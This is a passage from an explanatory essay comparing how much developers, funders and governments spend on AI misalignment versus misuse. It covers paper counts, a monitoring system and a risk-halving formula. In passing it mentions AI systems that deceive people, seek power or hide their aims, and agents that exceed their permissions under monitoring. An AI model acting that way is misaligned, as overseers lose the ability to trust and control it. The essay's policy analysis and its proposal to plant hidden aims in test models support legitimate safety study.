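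The narrow definition counts only work on systems that might deceive people or seek power. By that definition, developers seemed to do very little such work until recently. In the 2024 count of 80 safety papers from three companies, only three papers dealt with power-seeking.

The choice of definition can decide which risk seems to get more attention. Suppose a developer has 400 people who train models to follow instructions, 20 who look for hidden aims, and 60 who build safeguards and ban harmful customers. It has seven times as many people on misalignment as on misuse by the broad definition, but only a third as many by the narrow one.

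Some newer spending fits even the narrow definition but wouldn't show up in a count of researchers or papers. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the attack on Hugging Face takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If that work cost $1 billion, monitoring would add about $200 million, much of it to catch agents that exceed their permissions.

Spending against misuse has the same problem. Most of the $2.8 billion for American health emergencies goes toward preparing for natural outbreaks, radiation accidents and attackers who may never use AI, and only a small part is specific to AI. But a stockpiled drug works the same way whether or not a chatbot helped the attacker, so leaving out the whole sum would understate people's protection.

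The fairest comparison counts spending on both risks by the same rule. If flu vaccines count as work against misuse because they might help in an attack, then teaching models to follow instructions should count as work against misalignment because it might prevent a takeover. Misalignment looks most neglected when someone compares the narrow figure for it with the broad figure for misuse. Coefficient's grants allow a narrow comparison for both, and there misuse looks more neglected. In 2025 Coefficient gave more than five times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity, though some of the AI money went to security and training, which can also help against misuse.

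### What companies and universities publish

Another way to compare effort is to look at research papers. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated between January 2020 and March 2025. They used keywords and then an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers about safety and reliability, which the model sorted into eight subjects.

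The companies' safety research increasingly focused on work that developers do before releasing a model, mainly alignment and testing. Strauss and colleagues estimate that only 15 to 35 percent of the combined company and university papers on testing dealt in any depth with what happens after release. Research on bias came mostly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on subjects where deployed AI could do serious harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These made up 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 percent of the universities'. The difference was larger in some areas, such as misinformation, where they counted 53 university papers and 8 company papers after dividing credit among co-authors.

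This doesn't show that companies care more about misalignment than about misuse, because the study's categories don't match those two risks. "Alignment" in the study includes making a model helpful as well as preventing deception and power-seeking, so it has the same problem as Arb's estimate of 500 people. Misuse has no category of its own. Phishing and ransomware for commercial gain fall under risks after release, while attacks by "bad actors" and the theft of model weights fall under privacy and security. Most of the neglected subjects, such as copyright and medical errors, have little to do with catastrophe.

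Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to commercial incentives, because a company has little reason to publish research on the harm its products do, and partly to concern about existential risk, which they think draws attention to the model and away from how people use it. If they are right about the second cause, companies do some of their alignment research because their staff worry about existential risk rather than because customers demand it. That counts against the idea that misalignment gets attention only when it hurts a company's sales.

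The number of papers is a particularly poor measure of work against misuse. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, yet developers clearly do a great deal of both. They publish some of the results in reports on banned customers rather than in research papers, and they have good reason to keep their methods from attackers. Strauss and colleagues also found signs that companies, especially Google DeepMind, were publishing less research of every kind after 2023, perhaps to keep it from competitors.

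Even a count of published papers can miss much of the research. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the 2024 study, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy wrote that the study missed about half of Google DeepMind's work in his field. Oscar Delaney, who led it, replied that the papers Conmy listed had not turned up in the study's keyword search or on the company's website.

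### Why a larger budget can leave a larger risk

Spending doesn't show how much risk remains, because the first dollars usually achieve the most and some problems cost more to solve than others. One simple way to describe both effects is

residual risk = starting risk × (1/2)^(spending / *h*)

Here *h* is the amount of money that halves the risk each time it is spent, so a harder problem has a larger *h*. Suppose the risk from misuse starts at 10 percent, *h* is $2 billion and governments spend $6 billion. The risk halves three times, to 1.25 percent. The first $2 billion removes 5 percentage points, and the last $2 billion removes only 1.25.

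Suppose misalignment also starts at 10 percent but gets only $1 billion. If *h* is $250 million, the risk halves four times, to about 0.6 percent. That is half the risk from misuse, with a sixth of the spending. If *h* is $1 billion, the risk halves once, to 5 percent. Nobody knows *h* for either risk, so we can't tell from the budgets which case is closer to the truth.

The formula also assumes that money reduces every part of a risk equally. Suppose 2 of the 10 percentage points of misuse risk come from attackers whom these budgets don't affect, such as scientists with permission to handle dangerous viruses. Six billion dollars then reduces the other 8 points to 1, leaving a total of 3 percent. Another $6 billion would reduce the total only to about 2.1 percent. A few million dollars for checks on those scientists might reduce the risk more. Similarly, a developer could double the number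 of engineers who fix visible faults without reducing the risk from a model that hides its aims.

Money also takes time to have an effect. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is now the main limit on its impact, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. In 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving. Resolution still has to hire researchers and produce results. The rise in grants since 2024 is therefore a good reason to stop assuming that work on misalignment is severely underfunded, but it is only weak evidence that much of the risk has gone.

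### The figures that would help most

The most useful missing information is how developers divide their staff and computing power among training models to follow instructions, looking for deception and power-seeking, and stopping harmful customers. The total could be larger than all charitable grants combined, and outsiders can't work out these figures from papers or job titles. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could publish them in the safety reports that accompany their models. The Frontier Model Forum could write common definitions, since each company would otherwise be tempted to count all its training as alignment. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could check the numbers.

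Governments could break down their biodefense budgets into spending that helps only against deliberate attacks and spending that helps in any outbreak. In the United States, the White House budget office is best placed to do this because several departments spend the money. AISI and its American counterpart could report how many of their staff work on each risk. The OpenAI Foundation could publish its list of grants, which would show how much of Manifund's second-largest entry is for misuse.

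Knowing how much protection the spending buys would be even more useful. AISI has already measured how long an expert needs to defeat different models' biological safeguards. If developers published what those safeguards cost, outsiders could see how much protection an extra million dollars adds. For misalignment, a developer could plant hidden aims in test models, then publish how much it spent looking for them and what share its staff found.
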